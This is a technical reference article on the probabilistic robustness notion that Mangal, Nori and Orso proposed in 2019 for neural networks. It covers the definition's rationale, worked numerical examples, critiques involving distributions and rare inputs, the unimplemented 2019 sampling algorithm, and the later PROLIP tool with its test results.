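# Probabilistic robustness of neural networks as proposed by Mangal, Nori and Orso

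## Why the authors wanted a new notion of robustness

A neural network is probabilistically robust, roughly, if two similar inputs, picked at random from those it will receive in use, very probably produce similar outputs. Mangal, Nori and Orso proposed this notion in *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) as an alternative to definitions under which a single bad input, however improbable, disqualifies a network.

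In the abstract of their ten-minute talk, *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019), Ravi Mangal, Aditya Nori and Alessandro Orso described most existing definitions of robustness as either too weak to be useful or too strong for practical networks to satisfy. Their paper is on pages 93 to 96 of the New Ideas and Emerging Results volume of the 2019 International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE) in Montreal. It contains a definition and an algorithm that they were still implementing, but no experiments. At the time, Mangal was a doctoral student of Orso at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and Nori worked at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, England.

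### Adversarial examples and the two older definitions

A neural network is a function f that takes a vector (a list of numbers) and returns another vector. For an image classifier, the input might be the brightness of each pixel and the output a score for each label. The label with the highest score is the network's answer. Training adjusts the network's weights so that its outputs fit a collection of examples.

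In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could make a well-trained classifier mislabel it. Inputs altered in this way are called adversarial examples. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) reprints the familiar case of a panda image that is classified as a "gibbon" after faint noise is added. It also includes a doctored recording that people hear as a question about the time but a speech recogniser transcribes as an order to cancel a meeting.

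To say what "small" means, one needs a distance between inputs, written ‖x − x′‖. It could be the ordinary straight-line distance between two vectors, or the largest change to any single pixel. Two inputs are δ-close if their distance is at most δ. A network is locally robust at a chosen input x₀ if

∀x. ‖x₀ − x‖ ≤ δ ⟹ f(x₀) = f(x)

that is, if every input δ-close to x₀ gets the same output as x₀. Global robustness extends the requirement to every possible input:

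∀x, x′. ‖x − x′‖ ≤ δ ⟹ f(x) = f(x′)

Both formulas are as Mangal and colleagues wrote them. Probability appears in neither.

### The argument

To verify an ordinary program, one writes down what it should do and then proves that it does so. People turn to neural networks when they cannot write that down. For example, nobody has a formal description of what makes a picture a picture of a cat, only labelled pictures. In *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, a companion note for the DeepTest workshop at the same conference, Mangal, Nori and Orso draw the usual conclusion that full correctness cannot be specified, so researchers check partial properties such as fairness, privacy and robustness. How one defines the partial property then matters a great deal.

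Mangal, Nori and Orso consider local robustness too strong near x₀ and too weak elsewhere. It is too strong because it counts all δ-close inputs equally, so a network fails the test if it fails on even one neighbour that no camera would ever record. It is too weak because a proof at x₀ guarantees nothing about inputs that nobody examined, and there is no principled way to choose which inputs to examine.

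Early experiments support the complaint about choosing inputs. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that could prove properties of networks built from ReLUs, units that output max(0, x), and tested it on ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. The local robustness experiment covered one of the 45 networks at five arbitrary points. Three points passed even at δ = 0.1, the other two failed at δ = 0.05, and at one point the check for δ = 0.1 took about four hours. Five points are little evidence of robustness across a continuous space of encounters between aircraft. Katz, Barrett and colleagues acknowledged this gap in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), and suggested narrowing it by testing points drawn from a distribution thought to represent the input space. A distribution had therefore been suggested two years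 before the ICSE paper, but only as a way of picking test points.

Global robustness covers every input, but Mangal, Nori and Orso rejected it, arguing that it is computationally intractable to check and that most real networks are likely to violate it.

Mangal, Nori and Orso base their notion on two observations about how networks are used. First, real inputs come from some process in the world, and so from a probability distribution, even if nobody knows which one. Second, when there is no attacker, a failure on a very unlikely input may be acceptable in practice. For example, an attacker may search for a small change to a photograph that makes the network fail, but a camera pointed at a street will almost certainly never produce the altered image. If both observations hold, it makes sense to check how the network treats close pairs of inputs that are likely to occur, and to allow a small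 probability ε of failure.

The DeepTest note adds, as its first hypothesis, that training algorithms are inherently random and that this "strongly suggests" stating global correctness properties in probabilistic form. Mangal's doctoral dissertation, *Reasoning About Programs in Statistically Modeled First-Order Environments* (2020), offers an analogy with complexity theory. Worst-case complexity rates an algorithm by its slowest input, while average-case complexity rates it by its running time over a distribution of inputs, so an algorithm with a terrible worst case may still look perfectly good on average. Mangal similarly wanted correctness for the common case. He says himself that the analogy is loose. An average lets many good cases offset a bad one, while the new definition caps how often failures occur, regardless of how bad each one is.

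### How much of the complaint is about a formula

The global formula is even more restrictive than the 2019 paper says. When the input space is connected (all in one piece), only networks whose output never changes satisfy it.

Any two inputs a and b can be joined by a finite chain of inputs, each within δ of the next. The formula requires the output to stay the same at every step, so f(a) = f(b), and f is therefore constant. For greyscale images with pixel values from 0 to 1, with distance measured as the largest change to any pixel and δ = 0.1, ten steps are enough to get from any image to any other. A network that satisfied the formula would have to give a handwritten 3 and a handwritten 7 the same output. If pixels are stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255, f must still be constant as long as δ is at least one brightness level.

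Others have made the same point about classifiers. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) notes that some inputs lie arbitrarily close to a boundary between labels unless the model is degenerate. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that a classifier on real-valued inputs satisfies the formula only if it is constant.

In their ICSE paper, Mangal, Nori and Orso cite *Reluplex* for global robustness, but their definition requires δ-close inputs to produce equal outputs, while *Reluplex* requires only that each output change by no more than a fixed tolerance. A non-constant network can satisfy the *Reluplex* definition. Every ReLU network satisfies it for some tolerance, because such a network is made of finitely many linear pieces and its steepness is therefore limited, so one has to check whether the tolerance is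 small enough to be useful. Mangal, Nori and Orso did not invent the exact-equality version. *Boosting the Robustness Verification of DNN by Identifying the Achilles's Heel* (2018) uses it and calls it almost impossible to meet, and according to *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024), there is still no agreed definition of global robustness.

Izza and Marques-Silva object that a tolerance causes its own problem for classifiers, because different labels can have the highest score in two nearly equal sets of scores. Katz and colleagues see this as a merit, since one should expect only similar scores near a boundary between two labels. Later researchers found fixes that still compare labels. Leino and colleagues let the network abstain in a margin between classes. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) restricts the requirement to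 inputs that the network classifies with enough confidence.

All of these repairs are still worst-case requirements, covering every pair of inputs within their scope with no allowance for rare failures. The impossibility of the exact formula is therefore a reason to loosen "equal", but not to replace "all pairs" with "most pairs". The 2019 proposal makes both changes, bounding the change in output by a multiple of the change in input and requiring this only for most pairs. This makes it easy to attribute to the probability what the looser bound achieves alone.

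### Cost, and networks as people train them

The remaining case against global robustness is practical, and it was strong in 2019. To compare two free inputs, a solver must handle two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs. Solvers also save most of their work by showing that a ReLU's input stays on the same side of zero throughout the region under study, which they can do far less often over a whole input space than in a small ball around one point. Katz and colleagues could check local robustness for networks of several hundred nodes, but global robustness only for networks of a few dozen nodes.

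Global robustness has since become easier to verify. In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) report that the previous state of the art for a confidence-based version was 15 ReLUs, while their method handles layers of 500 and inputs of up to 561 dimensions. Two of their test networks are in actual use, one for recognising human activity on wearable devices and one for sorting particles at CERN. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a checker for the tolerance-based definition on 817 problems from aircraft control, digit recognition and other standard benchmarks, but they still describe the field as much underexplored. "Intractable" is now too strong a word for small networks, though it remains about right for large ones.

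Whether most networks violate global robustness depends on how people train them. Mangal explains in the dissertation that ordinary training follows the slope of a loss function, and that adding a logical constraint to this function tends to disrupt this process. There is no particular reason to expect a network trained without such a constraint to be robust everywhere. Leino and colleagues showed a year later that one can train for global robustness by building a bound on the network's steepness into the network itself. On handwritten digits, their model was both correct and provably locally robust for 63% of test images, at a straight-line radius of 1.58. This is real progress, but the other 37% of images lacked this guarantee, on one of the easiest datasets in the field.

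The hypothesis about random training is the weakest support Mangal, Nori and Orso offer. Once training ends, the network is a fixed function, and the probability in their definition is over inputs, not training runs. A deterministic training procedure would still learn from a finite sample and would still get some inputs wrong. Their better argument, in the same note, is that the inputs themselves are random. That argument requires a distribution over inputs, though, and they concede that the true one is typically unknown and has to be approximated from data.

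### Whether rare failures are tolerable

The premise that carries the most weight is the one about unlikely inputs, and it divides the field. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, object to methods that posit a distribution over inputs. Safety-critical applications typically need a worst-case analysis, they write, and adversarial examples often fill a negligibly small part of the input space. Their targets were two other proposals, one of them a rival measure by Stefan Webb and colleagues, but the objection applies to Mangal, Nori and Orso just as well. If the bad inputs are that rare, a network could have one beside every photograph it will ever see and still pass at a very small ε. (Cardelli and colleagues use probabilities too, but for networks whose weights are random. Over the inputs they keep the worst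 case.)

In the ICSE paper, Mangal and colleagues can tolerate rare bad inputs because they limit their definition to non-malicious settings. An attacker would supply such inputs on purpose, however rare they are, but without an attacker their rarity makes them harmless. Mangal and colleagues give this some support in their 2023 paper, where they argue that adversarial examples are, almost by design, hard to sample from the distribution of natural inputs.

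The answer meets only part of the objection, because a system can be safety-critical without being under attack. A system that fails on one natural input in a million and handles a hundred million inputs a day will fail about a hundred times a day with nobody attacking it. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm a failure does, which ε does not measure. Defenders of probabilistic definitions usually reply that users can set the threshold to suit the application; *PRBench* (2025) argues that many applications only need the risk kept below an acceptable level. That seems right, but it leaves out applications where nobody can name an acceptable level, or where the level is so low that no one could estimate the probability accurately enough to check it.

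*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) takes a position in between, arguing that the reason for demanding worst-case robustness at an individual input is often clear, but that the same demand is harder to justify for a classifier as a whole. Most robustness research still concerns the worst case, according to *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025).

Mangal later gave reasons for caring about worst-case robustness, two of which do not depend on an attacker. One is conceptual soundness, which means that a network should base its answer on features that people would recognise as good grounds for it. Mangal and colleagues imagine a classifier that calls a cat a dog because there is a tennis ball in the picture. They argue that an adversarial perturbation is evidence of the same fault, because meaningless noise can change the answer only if the network uses some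 feature it ought to ignore. This argument still applies, at least in part, when there is no attacker. A perturbation that never occurs in nature can still show that the network has learned the wrong thing, which may do damage elsewhere, for instance if the inputs change after deployment. But the cat with the tennis ball is an ordinary photograph, and proving that tiny perturbations of it do not change the classifier's answer would not correct that answer.

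The other reason concerns whole systems, such as an aircraft that steers by camera. Studies of such systems found that a more accurate vision network can lead to stronger formal safety guarantees for the system. Separately, networks trained for robustness tended to be more accurate at the points where they were locally robust. Together, these findings suggest that robustness helps safety, though the link between robustness and accuracy is a correlation. Mangal, Nori and Orso could largely accept this argument, because accuracy is how often a network is right on the inputs the system meets, and failures on inputs the camera never delivers don't reduce it.

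## What probabilistic robustness says

For an input distribution D and chosen numbers k, δ and ε, a network f is probabilistically robust if

Pr_{x, x′ ∼ D} ( ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ k · ‖x′ − x‖ | ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ ) ≥ 1 − ε

The vertical bar means "given that", so the formula considers only pairs of inputs drawn from D that are δ-close. Among these pairs, the outputs must differ by at most k times as much as the inputs do, with probability at least 1 − ε. The formula comes from the ICSE paper. In 2020, Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues kept it in *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*, but wrote r for δ and renamed the property probabilistic Lipschitzness.

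### The parts of the formula

The two draws are independent. The ICSE paper leaves this implicit, but *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* writes the distribution of the pair as D ⊗ D, the usual notation for independent draws. Mangal also relies on independence in the dissertation when he squares the probability that one draw lands in a region to get the probability that both do.

Because the formula conditions on closeness, it equals the probability that a pair is close and obeys the bound, divided by the probability that it is close. Distant pairs count toward neither probability. The ICSE paper also paraphrases the property as a proof for δ-close pairs whose "cumulative probability is at least (1 − ε)". Read literally, that would usually be impossible, because close pairs rarely make up that much of all pairs. The formula requires only that, among close pairs, the probability of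 obeying the bound is at least 1 − ε.

The Lipschitz bound replaces the older definitions' requirement that outputs be equal. It lets the output change by at most k units for each unit of change in the input. Raising k or ε always makes the property easier to satisfy. Mangal and colleagues call ε a "tunable knob" for trading the strength of the property against the difficulty of checking it. The effect of δ is less simple, as the example below shows.

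Mangal and colleagues point out that if ε = 0 and δ is unbounded, the formula becomes the ordinary k-Lipschitz property. However, ε = 0 requires the bound to hold with probability 1, which covers every pair of inputs only if D gives some probability to every part of the input space. Where D gives none, the formula does not constrain f.

### Scores in place of labels

The bound uses a distance between outputs. Labels such as "cat" and "dog" have no built-in distance, so Mangal and colleagues require f to return real numbers. The definition still covers classifiers that compute a score for each label. A final layer called a softmax can turn these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the definition is applied to those numbers.

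One could instead set the distance between two labels at 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. The bound would then require inputs closer than 1/k to have the same label, which is the old equality requirement. But an ordinary classifier can meet this requirement if it only has to hold with high probability, because only pairs on opposite sides of a boundary fail. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) defines such a version, the probability that two close draws receive the same label. So either of the two changes made in 2019, the looser bound or the allowance for rare failures, would have been enough on its own to let non-constant classifiers pass.

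Using scores has a drawback, because a value of k means little until their scale is fixed. Dividing all of a classifier's raw scores by 1,000 before the softmax leaves the same label winning on every input, but it lowers the limit that the scores' steepness sets on how fast the outputs can change by a factor of a thousand. Dividing by a large enough number makes any ReLU classifier pass for any positive k, at ε = 0, without changing any predicted label.

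Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, suggest one way to fix it. They prove that a correct label cannot change within distance δ if its score is at least 2 higher than every other label's and no score changes faster than 1/δ. They also prove that a classifier with these properties exists whenever inputs of different classes are at least 2δ apart. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they found that any two training images from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. For those images, δ could therefore be 0.106 and k could be 1/δ, or about 9.4.

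Without such a lead, a label can flip even though the bound holds, so Izza and Marques-Silva's objection to tolerances applies here too. If k = 10 and two inputs are 0.01 apart, each score may move by up to 0.1. A classifier may then give "cat" 0.52 and "dog" 0.48 at one input, and the reverse at the other. To prevent this, Leino and colleagues require the winning score to lead each rival by more than δ times the sum of the two scores' Lipschitz constants, which here would be 0.2. A pair can also violate the bound while keeping the same label, for example if "cat" falls from 0.99 to 0.80 over the same distance. So ε does not limit how often labels change. It does not limit how often they are wrong either, since a network with constant output passes at ε = 0.

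### A worked example

The following example is this reference's own. Let the inputs be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and let

f(x) = 100 · ReLU(x − 0.5) − 100 · ReLU(x − 0.51)

This small network f outputs 0 up to x = 0.5, rises to 1 at x = 0.51 and stays at 1 after that. Let δ = 0.01 and k = 10. The slope of f is 100 on the ramp, ten times k, and zero everywhere else.

Consider pairs at a fixed distance t ≤ 0.01, and let x be the left-hand input. The output rises by 100 times the length of ramp that lies between x and x + t. The pair violates the bound if this exceeds 10t, which means that more than a tenth of the gap must lie on the ramp. That happens when x is between 0.5 − 0.9t and 0.51 − 0.1t, a stretch of length 0.01 + 0.8t. In all, x can lie anywhere from 0 to 1 − t. Integrate both lengths over t, and double them because either draw may be the left-hand one:

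Pr(close and violating) = 2 ∫₀^0.01 (0.01 + 0.8t) dt = 0.00028

Pr(close) = 2 ∫₀^0.01 (1 − t) dt = 0.0199

The ratio is 0.0141. About 1.4% of close pairs violate the bound, so f is probabilistically robust at ε = 0.02 but not at ε = 0.01.

The share of inputs with a violating neighbour is 2.8%, twice the share of violating pairs. An input to the left of the ramp has a violating neighbour if it is less than 0.009 from the ramp, because more than a tenth of the gap between it and its farthest neighbour then lies on the ramp. The same holds on the right, so every input between 0.491 and 0.519 has a violating neighbour.

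Learning theorists use a related measure, the probability of drawing an input that breaks the bound with at least one other input. *A Novel Data-Dependent Learning Paradigm for Large Hypothesis Classes* (2025) uses it and traces the idea to work by Urner and Ben-David in 2013. They already used the name probabilistic Lipschitzness, but for how the true labels vary across the data, and without a limit δ on distance. For f, this kind of measure would give 19%, since every input between 0.41 and 0.60 breaks the bound with some other input. "Probabilistic Lipschitzness" can therefore mean either property, which matters when comparing results.

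In the example, the share of violating pairs rises and then falls as δ grows. As δ shrinks towards 0, the share approaches 1%, which is the share of inputs on the ramp. At δ = 0.1 it is 5.3%. At δ = 1, where all pairs count as close, it is 1% again, because f never changes by more than 1 and so pairs more than 0.1 apart cannot violate the bound. At ε = 0.02, f therefore passes for δ = 0.01, fails for δ = 0.1 and passes again for δ = 1. With local or global robustness, a proof at one radius also holds for every smaller radius. This is not true of probabilistic robustness, because a larger δ adds pairs that satisfy the bound as well as pairs that violate it.

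### Rare groups and attackers

The probability in the definition is an average over close pairs, so a network can satisfy the definition even if it always fails for some group of inputs. Small groups are especially easy to miss because the definition counts pairs. Suppose 1% of a car's photographs are taken in fog, foggy photographs are never close to clear ones, and two foggy photographs are as likely to be close as two clear ones. Both draws are foggy with probability 0.01² and both clear with probability 0.99², so foggy pairs make up only about 0.01% of the close pairs. The network could violate the bound on every one of them and still pass at ε = 0.001.

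Groups with many near-duplicates have the opposite effect. If a parked car keeps photographing the same wall, those images may supply most of the close pairs and dominate the result. The definition weights an input by its own probability and by the total probability of the inputs near it. Someone worried about fog would have to restate the property with D restricted to foggy photographs.

An attacker can ignore D. In the worked example, an attacker who can choose the input will choose 0.505, where every neighbour within 0.01 breaks the bound, which raises the failure rate from 1.4% to 100%. An attacker who can only shift a natural input by up to 0.01 succeeds on 2.8% of inputs. The gap between this and the rate for natural pairs is small here because the input is a single number, but it can be far larger for an image, which an attacker can change in thousands of directions. Probabilistic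 robustness is meant for settings without attackers, and it does not guarantee security or robustness at any particular input.

### How often two draws are close

The formula draws both inputs independently from D, so its close pairs are photographs that were taken separately and happen to be nearly identical. A photograph and a noisy copy of it don't form such a pair, because the copy depends on the original. This fits poorly with the usual reason for wanting robustness, that dust, noise or a change of light may disturb an image. Such disturbances matter here only through their effect on D, whereas definitions that disturb one input at random measure robustness to them directly.

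In many dimensions, independent draws are almost never close. Let x and x′ each consist of 100 independent standard normal numbers. Each coordinate of x′ − x then has variance 2, so half the squared distance follows a chi-square distribution with 100 degrees of freedom. For the two draws to lie within distance 1, that quantity must be at most 1/2, and the probability is

Pr(χ²₁₀₀ ≤ 1/2) ≈ (1/4)⁵⁰ · e^(−1/4) / 50! ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁹⁵

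The typical distance between two inputs is about 14. The conditional probability in the definition still exists, because the chance that two inputs are close is not exactly zero, but it describes pairs that will never occur in practice. A network could pass or fail solely because of its behavior on those pairs.

This figure does not carry over to real images, which cluster much more than normal noise, but the available measurements suggest that the problem is serious. Among 10,000 images from the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, the closest two showing different digits are 3.03 apart in straight-line distance, according to *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020). Those images form about 50 million pairs, of which roughly 45 million join different digits. None of these 45 million counts as close at δ = 1.58, the radius that Leino and colleagues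 used for digits. In four image collections, Yang and colleagues found that images of different classes were at least three times as far apart as the usual attack radius, except for a few duplicated or very noisy images. They measured distance by the most changed pixel.

So at a small δ, almost all the pairs that meet the condition come from the same class. These pairs test whether the scores are steady within a class, but they test little of the space between classes, where classifiers change their answers and adversarial examples often lie.

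Khan and colleagues avoided the shortage of close pairs by setting δ to the median distance between training points, so that about half of all pairs counted as close. This made the probability easy to estimate on both real and simulated data, and it suited their purpose of relating a classifier's smoothness to the stability of explanations of its answers. But two images that far apart may have little in common, so the result gives no specific information about small changes.

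### Choosing the distribution

Everything above depends on D, which is usually unknown. Mangal and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that a proof requires a known distribution. They advised using a standard distribution when the true one is unknown and wrote that one could "still infer useful information about the neural network" from it, but they did not say what that information would be.

A uniform distribution over pixel values is a poor choice for images, because it produces static and practically never a digit or a street. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) calls this choice "naive", because it does not correspond to meaningful regions of the input space and the failures it finds may not be meaningful either. It also makes two sampled images even less likely to be close. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, two uniform draws for one pixel differ by at most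 0.1 with probability 0.19, so the probability that all 784 pixels of two MNIST-sized images are this close is 0.19⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻⁵⁶⁵. A standard distribution is more defensible when the inputs are a few physical quantities with known ranges, such as the speeds and angles given to a collision-avoidance network.

In 2020, Mangal and colleagues replaced the standard distribution with a learned generative model. In their experiments, they draw 100 standard normal numbers z and pass them through a trained network g, whose output g(z) resembles an image from the training data. D is then the distribution of g(z). This is a clear improvement, since D now favours realistic images, and because g is itself a network with known weights, one can reason about it mathematically. (*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* also learns D from examples, but with a probabilistic program, a model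 built from linked random variables. It adds the requirement that D should avoid the true boundaries between classes as far as possible, which would keep legitimate changes of label from counting as failures.)

A proof about g(z) is a proof about the model, and the closeness condition makes it hard to transfer to the world. Let τ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the real process assign to any event. For two draws, the difference is at most 2τ. If close pairs have probability q under the model, and q is greater than 2τ, then all one can conclude about the real failure rate among close pairs is

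real failure rate ≤ (εq + 2τ) / (q − 2τ)

In the worked example, q is 0.0199. If the uniform distribution were only a model of the real inputs, with an error of τ = 0.001, the guaranteed upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 1.4% to 12.7%. At τ = 0.01, there would be no guarantee. The model has to be more accurate when close pairs are rarer, and they are probably very rare for images.

For a generative model of images, τ may be 1, its maximum. A network that takes 100 numbers as input can generate only images in an at most 100-dimensional part of the 784-dimensional space of MNIST images. A little sensor noise is enough to move a real image out of that part. The model then assigns real images probability zero, so τ is 1 and the inequality is useless. One could still relate each real image to a nearby generated one, but only after showing that f is stable between the two, which is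 local robustness again.

Models can also miss whole kinds of input. If the training photographs contain no fog, g will probably not produce any, so a proof will not cover foggy scenes. Even a perfect model of the training data describes only the conditions in which the data were collected. Mangal acknowledges in the dissertation that a certificate holds for one fixed distribution, while a network may be deployed in similar but not identical environments. He leaves certifying a network for a family of distributions to future work.

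## How the property was to be checked

Nobody can run a network on every close pair of inputs, so Mangal, Nori and Orso planned to work out mathematically where violations could occur and then sample randomly only there. They published this algorithm in 2019 but never built it. In 2020 they replaced it with PROLIP, which computes bounds without sampling.

### The 2019 algorithm

Most program analysis tools handle one run at a time, but the Lipschitz property compares two. In the ICSE paper, Mangal and colleagues address this by placing two copies of the network side by side, a standard technique in program verification. The combined network takes a pair (x, x′) and returns (f(x), f(x′)). Two runs of f are now one run of the combined network, so the usual tools apply.

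The algorithm then uses abstract interpretation to look for pairs of inputs that violate the Lipschitz bound. This technique computes a region certain to contain every behaviour of a program, without running the program on each input. The analysis runs backwards, from a condition on the outputs to the inputs that could meet it. A linear layer is easy to reverse. If y = 3x + 1, for example, then y > 7 means x > 2. A ReLU splits the problem into two cases, for positive and negative inputs. The result is a set of polyhedra, which are flat-faced regions described by linear inequalities. They contain every pair that violates the bound, and may also contain some that obey it.

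One can do this by hand for the ramp network in the worked example, which rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0.5 and x = 0.51. If k = 10, x lies to the left of the ramp and x′ lies on it, the bound fails when 100(x′ − 0.5) > 10(x′ − x), which simplifies to 9x′ + x > 5. Together with the limits on x and x′, this inequality defines a triangle in the plane of all pairs (x, x′). The other cases give seven more polygons, so even a network with two ReLUs needs eight.

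The last stage is sampling. The algorithm draws pairs from each polyhedron p, rejects those that are not δ-close, and runs the network on the rest to see which really violate the bound. Because Mangal specifies in the dissertation that the draws are uniform over p, the algorithm must reweight them to reflect D. This is importance sampling, which estimates a rare event by sampling where it is common and then correcting for having done so. If D(x) is the probability density at x and N is the number of pairs drawn, the estimate for p works out as

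e = (1/N) · Σ vol(p) · D(x) · D(x′)

where the sum runs over the close pairs that violate the bound and vol(p) is the volume of p. The algorithm adds up the estimates for all polyhedra and declares the network probabilistically robust unless the total exceeds ε.

### Why the two techniques need each other

In the DeepTest note, Mangal and colleagues argue that neither of the usual approaches, verification and testing, suits a probabilistic property. Verification tries to prove that a program is correct on all inputs, which is more than the property requires. Testing looks for an input on which the program fails, but one failure does not show that failures are too common. A simple alternative is to draw inputs from D and count the violations, but if violations are rare, an accurate count may take too many samples to be practical. Their second hypothesis is therefore that one can check probabilistic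 properties by sampling, using symbolic analysis (reasoning about the network's formulas instead of running it) to reduce the number of samples.

For the ramp network, with inputs uniform between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.01, only 0.028% of independent pairs are both close and in violation, so plain sampling finds one in about 3,600 draws. The eight polygons cover 1% of all pairs, and sampling inside them finds a close violating pair in about 36 draws. Most of the draws still wasted are pairs that are too far apart. In this example closeness is a pair of linear inequalities, so the algorithm could have avoided wasting any draws by adding those inequalities to the polygons before sampling.

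The analysis needs sampling too, because the polyhedra can be much larger than the set of real violations. If an analysis merged the eight polygons into the smallest square containing them all, the square would have a probability of 3.6%, over a hundred times that of a close violating pair. Sampling removes this excess. *On the probabilistic analysis of neural networks* (2020), by other researchers, also combines symbolic analysis with probability. It describes a method that measures the size of the solution set, with a case study on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks.

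### A missing division

The definition limits the share of close pairs that violate the bound, but the algorithm appears to compute the probability that a pair is close and also violates the bound. To get the share, this probability must be divided by the probability that a pair is close, and neither the ICSE paper nor the dissertation includes that step. This is this report's own reading of the two texts, and the omission may be an oversight in a brief sketch of the algorithm.

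For the ramp network, the algorithm's total would be about 0.028%, although 1.4% of close pairs violate the bound. At ε = 0.01, the algorithm would therefore pass this network even though it fails the definition. The total can also never exceed the probability that a pair is close, so every network passes when that probability is below ε. In the earlier example with 100 normal numbers, that probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁹⁵, so no network could fail at any realistic ε.

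The ICSE paper describes the average less exactly than the dissertation, so a reader could take N to be the number of accepted pairs only. That reading does not help, because the result would then depend on which polyhedra the analysis uses. For the ramp network it would be 0.19% with the eight exact polygons, but 1.4% with a single polygon covering all pairs.

The ICSE paper also describes a naive method that adds up the probability of all close pairs that obey the bound and checks whether the total is greater than 1 − ε. This method has the opposite fault of being too strict. Close pairs make up only 2% of all pairs in the example, so the ramp network would fail at any ε below 0.98.

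The fix is to compare the algorithm's total with ε times the probability of a close pair. In the example, the limit becomes 0.02%, and the algorithm correctly rejects the network at ε = 0.01. But this requires estimating the probability of a close pair, which is hard when the inputs are images, though easy when each input is a single number.

### Why the algorithm was abandoned

In the 2020 paper on PROLIP, Mangal and colleagues said they had not implemented the earlier algorithm. The dissertation calls it "impractical and undesirable" because it involves too many polyhedra, sampling takes too much computation, and the answer is not certain.

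According to Mangal, the number of polyhedra needed just to express a violation grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. This depends partly on the choice of distance. If distance means the largest change in any coordinate, a violation means that some output rises or falls by more than k times the change in every input. Two polyhedra per output can express that, or 20 for a classifier of ten digits. But the number grows as the analysis moves back through the ReLUs, whichever distance is used. The MNIST classifier that Mangal and colleagues used in 2020 has 256 ReLUs in its first layer. Two copies of it have 512, which can be on or off in up to 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, combinations. Merging polyhedra could keep the number down, but the sampling would then have to make up for the lost precision.

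Sampling takes a lot of computation because a pair of MNIST images has 1,568 coordinates, and even approximating the volume of a polyhedron in that many dimensions is slow. Computing the weights also requires the density of D at each sampled image. A generative model makes it easy to draw images but does not generally provide their density, so the algorithm is poorly suited to the kind of distribution that Mangal and colleagues later chose.

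Finally, sampling can only support statements of the form "with a high probability, the neural network is probabilistically robust". This seems the least serious of Mangal's objections. D is usually an approximation, so a small, known chance of error in the check would often matter less than the unknown error in D. However, the 2019 algorithm leaves the number of samples and the resulting confidence unspecified, so it would need more work to provide even a statistical guarantee.

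### How PROLIP works

Mangal and colleagues presented PROLIP at the Static Analysis Symposium in November 2020. It works forwards, starting from the random numbers z that a generative model g turns into images. The user chooses a box of values for z, with a lower and an upper limit for each number. PROLIP then does the following:

1. It passes the box through g by interval arithmetic. For example, if a lies between 0 and 1 and b between 1 and 2, then 2a − 3b lies between −6 and −1. The result is a box of images that contains every image g can produce from the chosen values of z.
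2. It bounds the derivatives of f over that box of images. A ReLU has slope 1 if its input is positive and 0 if it is negative. Where the intervals do not settle the sign, PROLIP allows for both. Multiplying through the layers gives an interval for the rate at which each output can change with each input.
3. It takes the largest absolute value in each of these intervals and computes the most that the resulting matrix can stretch any vector. This number, k_U, is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of f over the box of images.
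4. It computes the diagonal d of the box of images, which is the greatest possible distance between two images in it, and the exact probability that two independent draws of z both land in the original box.

For the ramp network, k_U is 0 on the box from 0.3 to 0.4, because both ReLUs are off throughout. On the box from 0.495 to 0.505, k_U is 100, because the first ReLU may be on or off.

Mangal and colleagues prove that, with at least the probability computed in step 4, two random draws both come from the box and obey the Lipschitz bound with constant k_U. This method avoids the main drawbacks of the 2019 algorithm. It uses no samples, so the result is certain for the given g, and it does not have to track a growing number of polyhedra. The probability of a box under a normal distribution is also easy to compute because it is a product of one-dimensional probabilities. However, the method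 is less precise, because a box does not capture any relation between pixels and so may contain many images that g cannot produce.

### What the tests found

Mangal and colleagues tested PROLIP on one classifier for MNIST digits and two for CIFAR-10 photographs, each with a generator that takes 100 random numbers. For each classifier, they drew five random centres and put boxes of three sizes around each, making 15 boxes. The table gives k_U by half-width, the distance from a box's centre to its boundary in each coordinate.

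| Classifier | Half-width 0.00001 | Half-width 0.001 | Half-width 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10.7 to 17.5 | 115.4 | 115.4 |
| CIFAR-10, small | 181,000 to 325,000 | 422,000 | 422,000 |
| CIFAR-10, large | 5.3 to 6.7 × 10¹⁴ | 8.1 × 10¹⁴ | 8.1 × 10¹⁴ |

Mangal and colleagues explain that the bounds stop growing because the interval arithmetic has expanded the box of images to cover the classifier's whole input space. At a half-width of 0.001, PROLIP's bound is therefore no longer limited to a neighbourhood of similar images. The MNIST bound of 115.4 holds for all pairs of images, so the classifier has the Lipschitz property everywhere for any k of at least 115.4, and no probability needs to be calculated. Checking a smaller k would require much smaller boxes.

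Those larger boxes are also useless for showing that two images are close. The generator's last layer keeps each of the 784 pixel values between −1 and 1, so a box covering the whole range has a diagonal of 2√784 = 56. With a δ that large, every pair of images would count as close.

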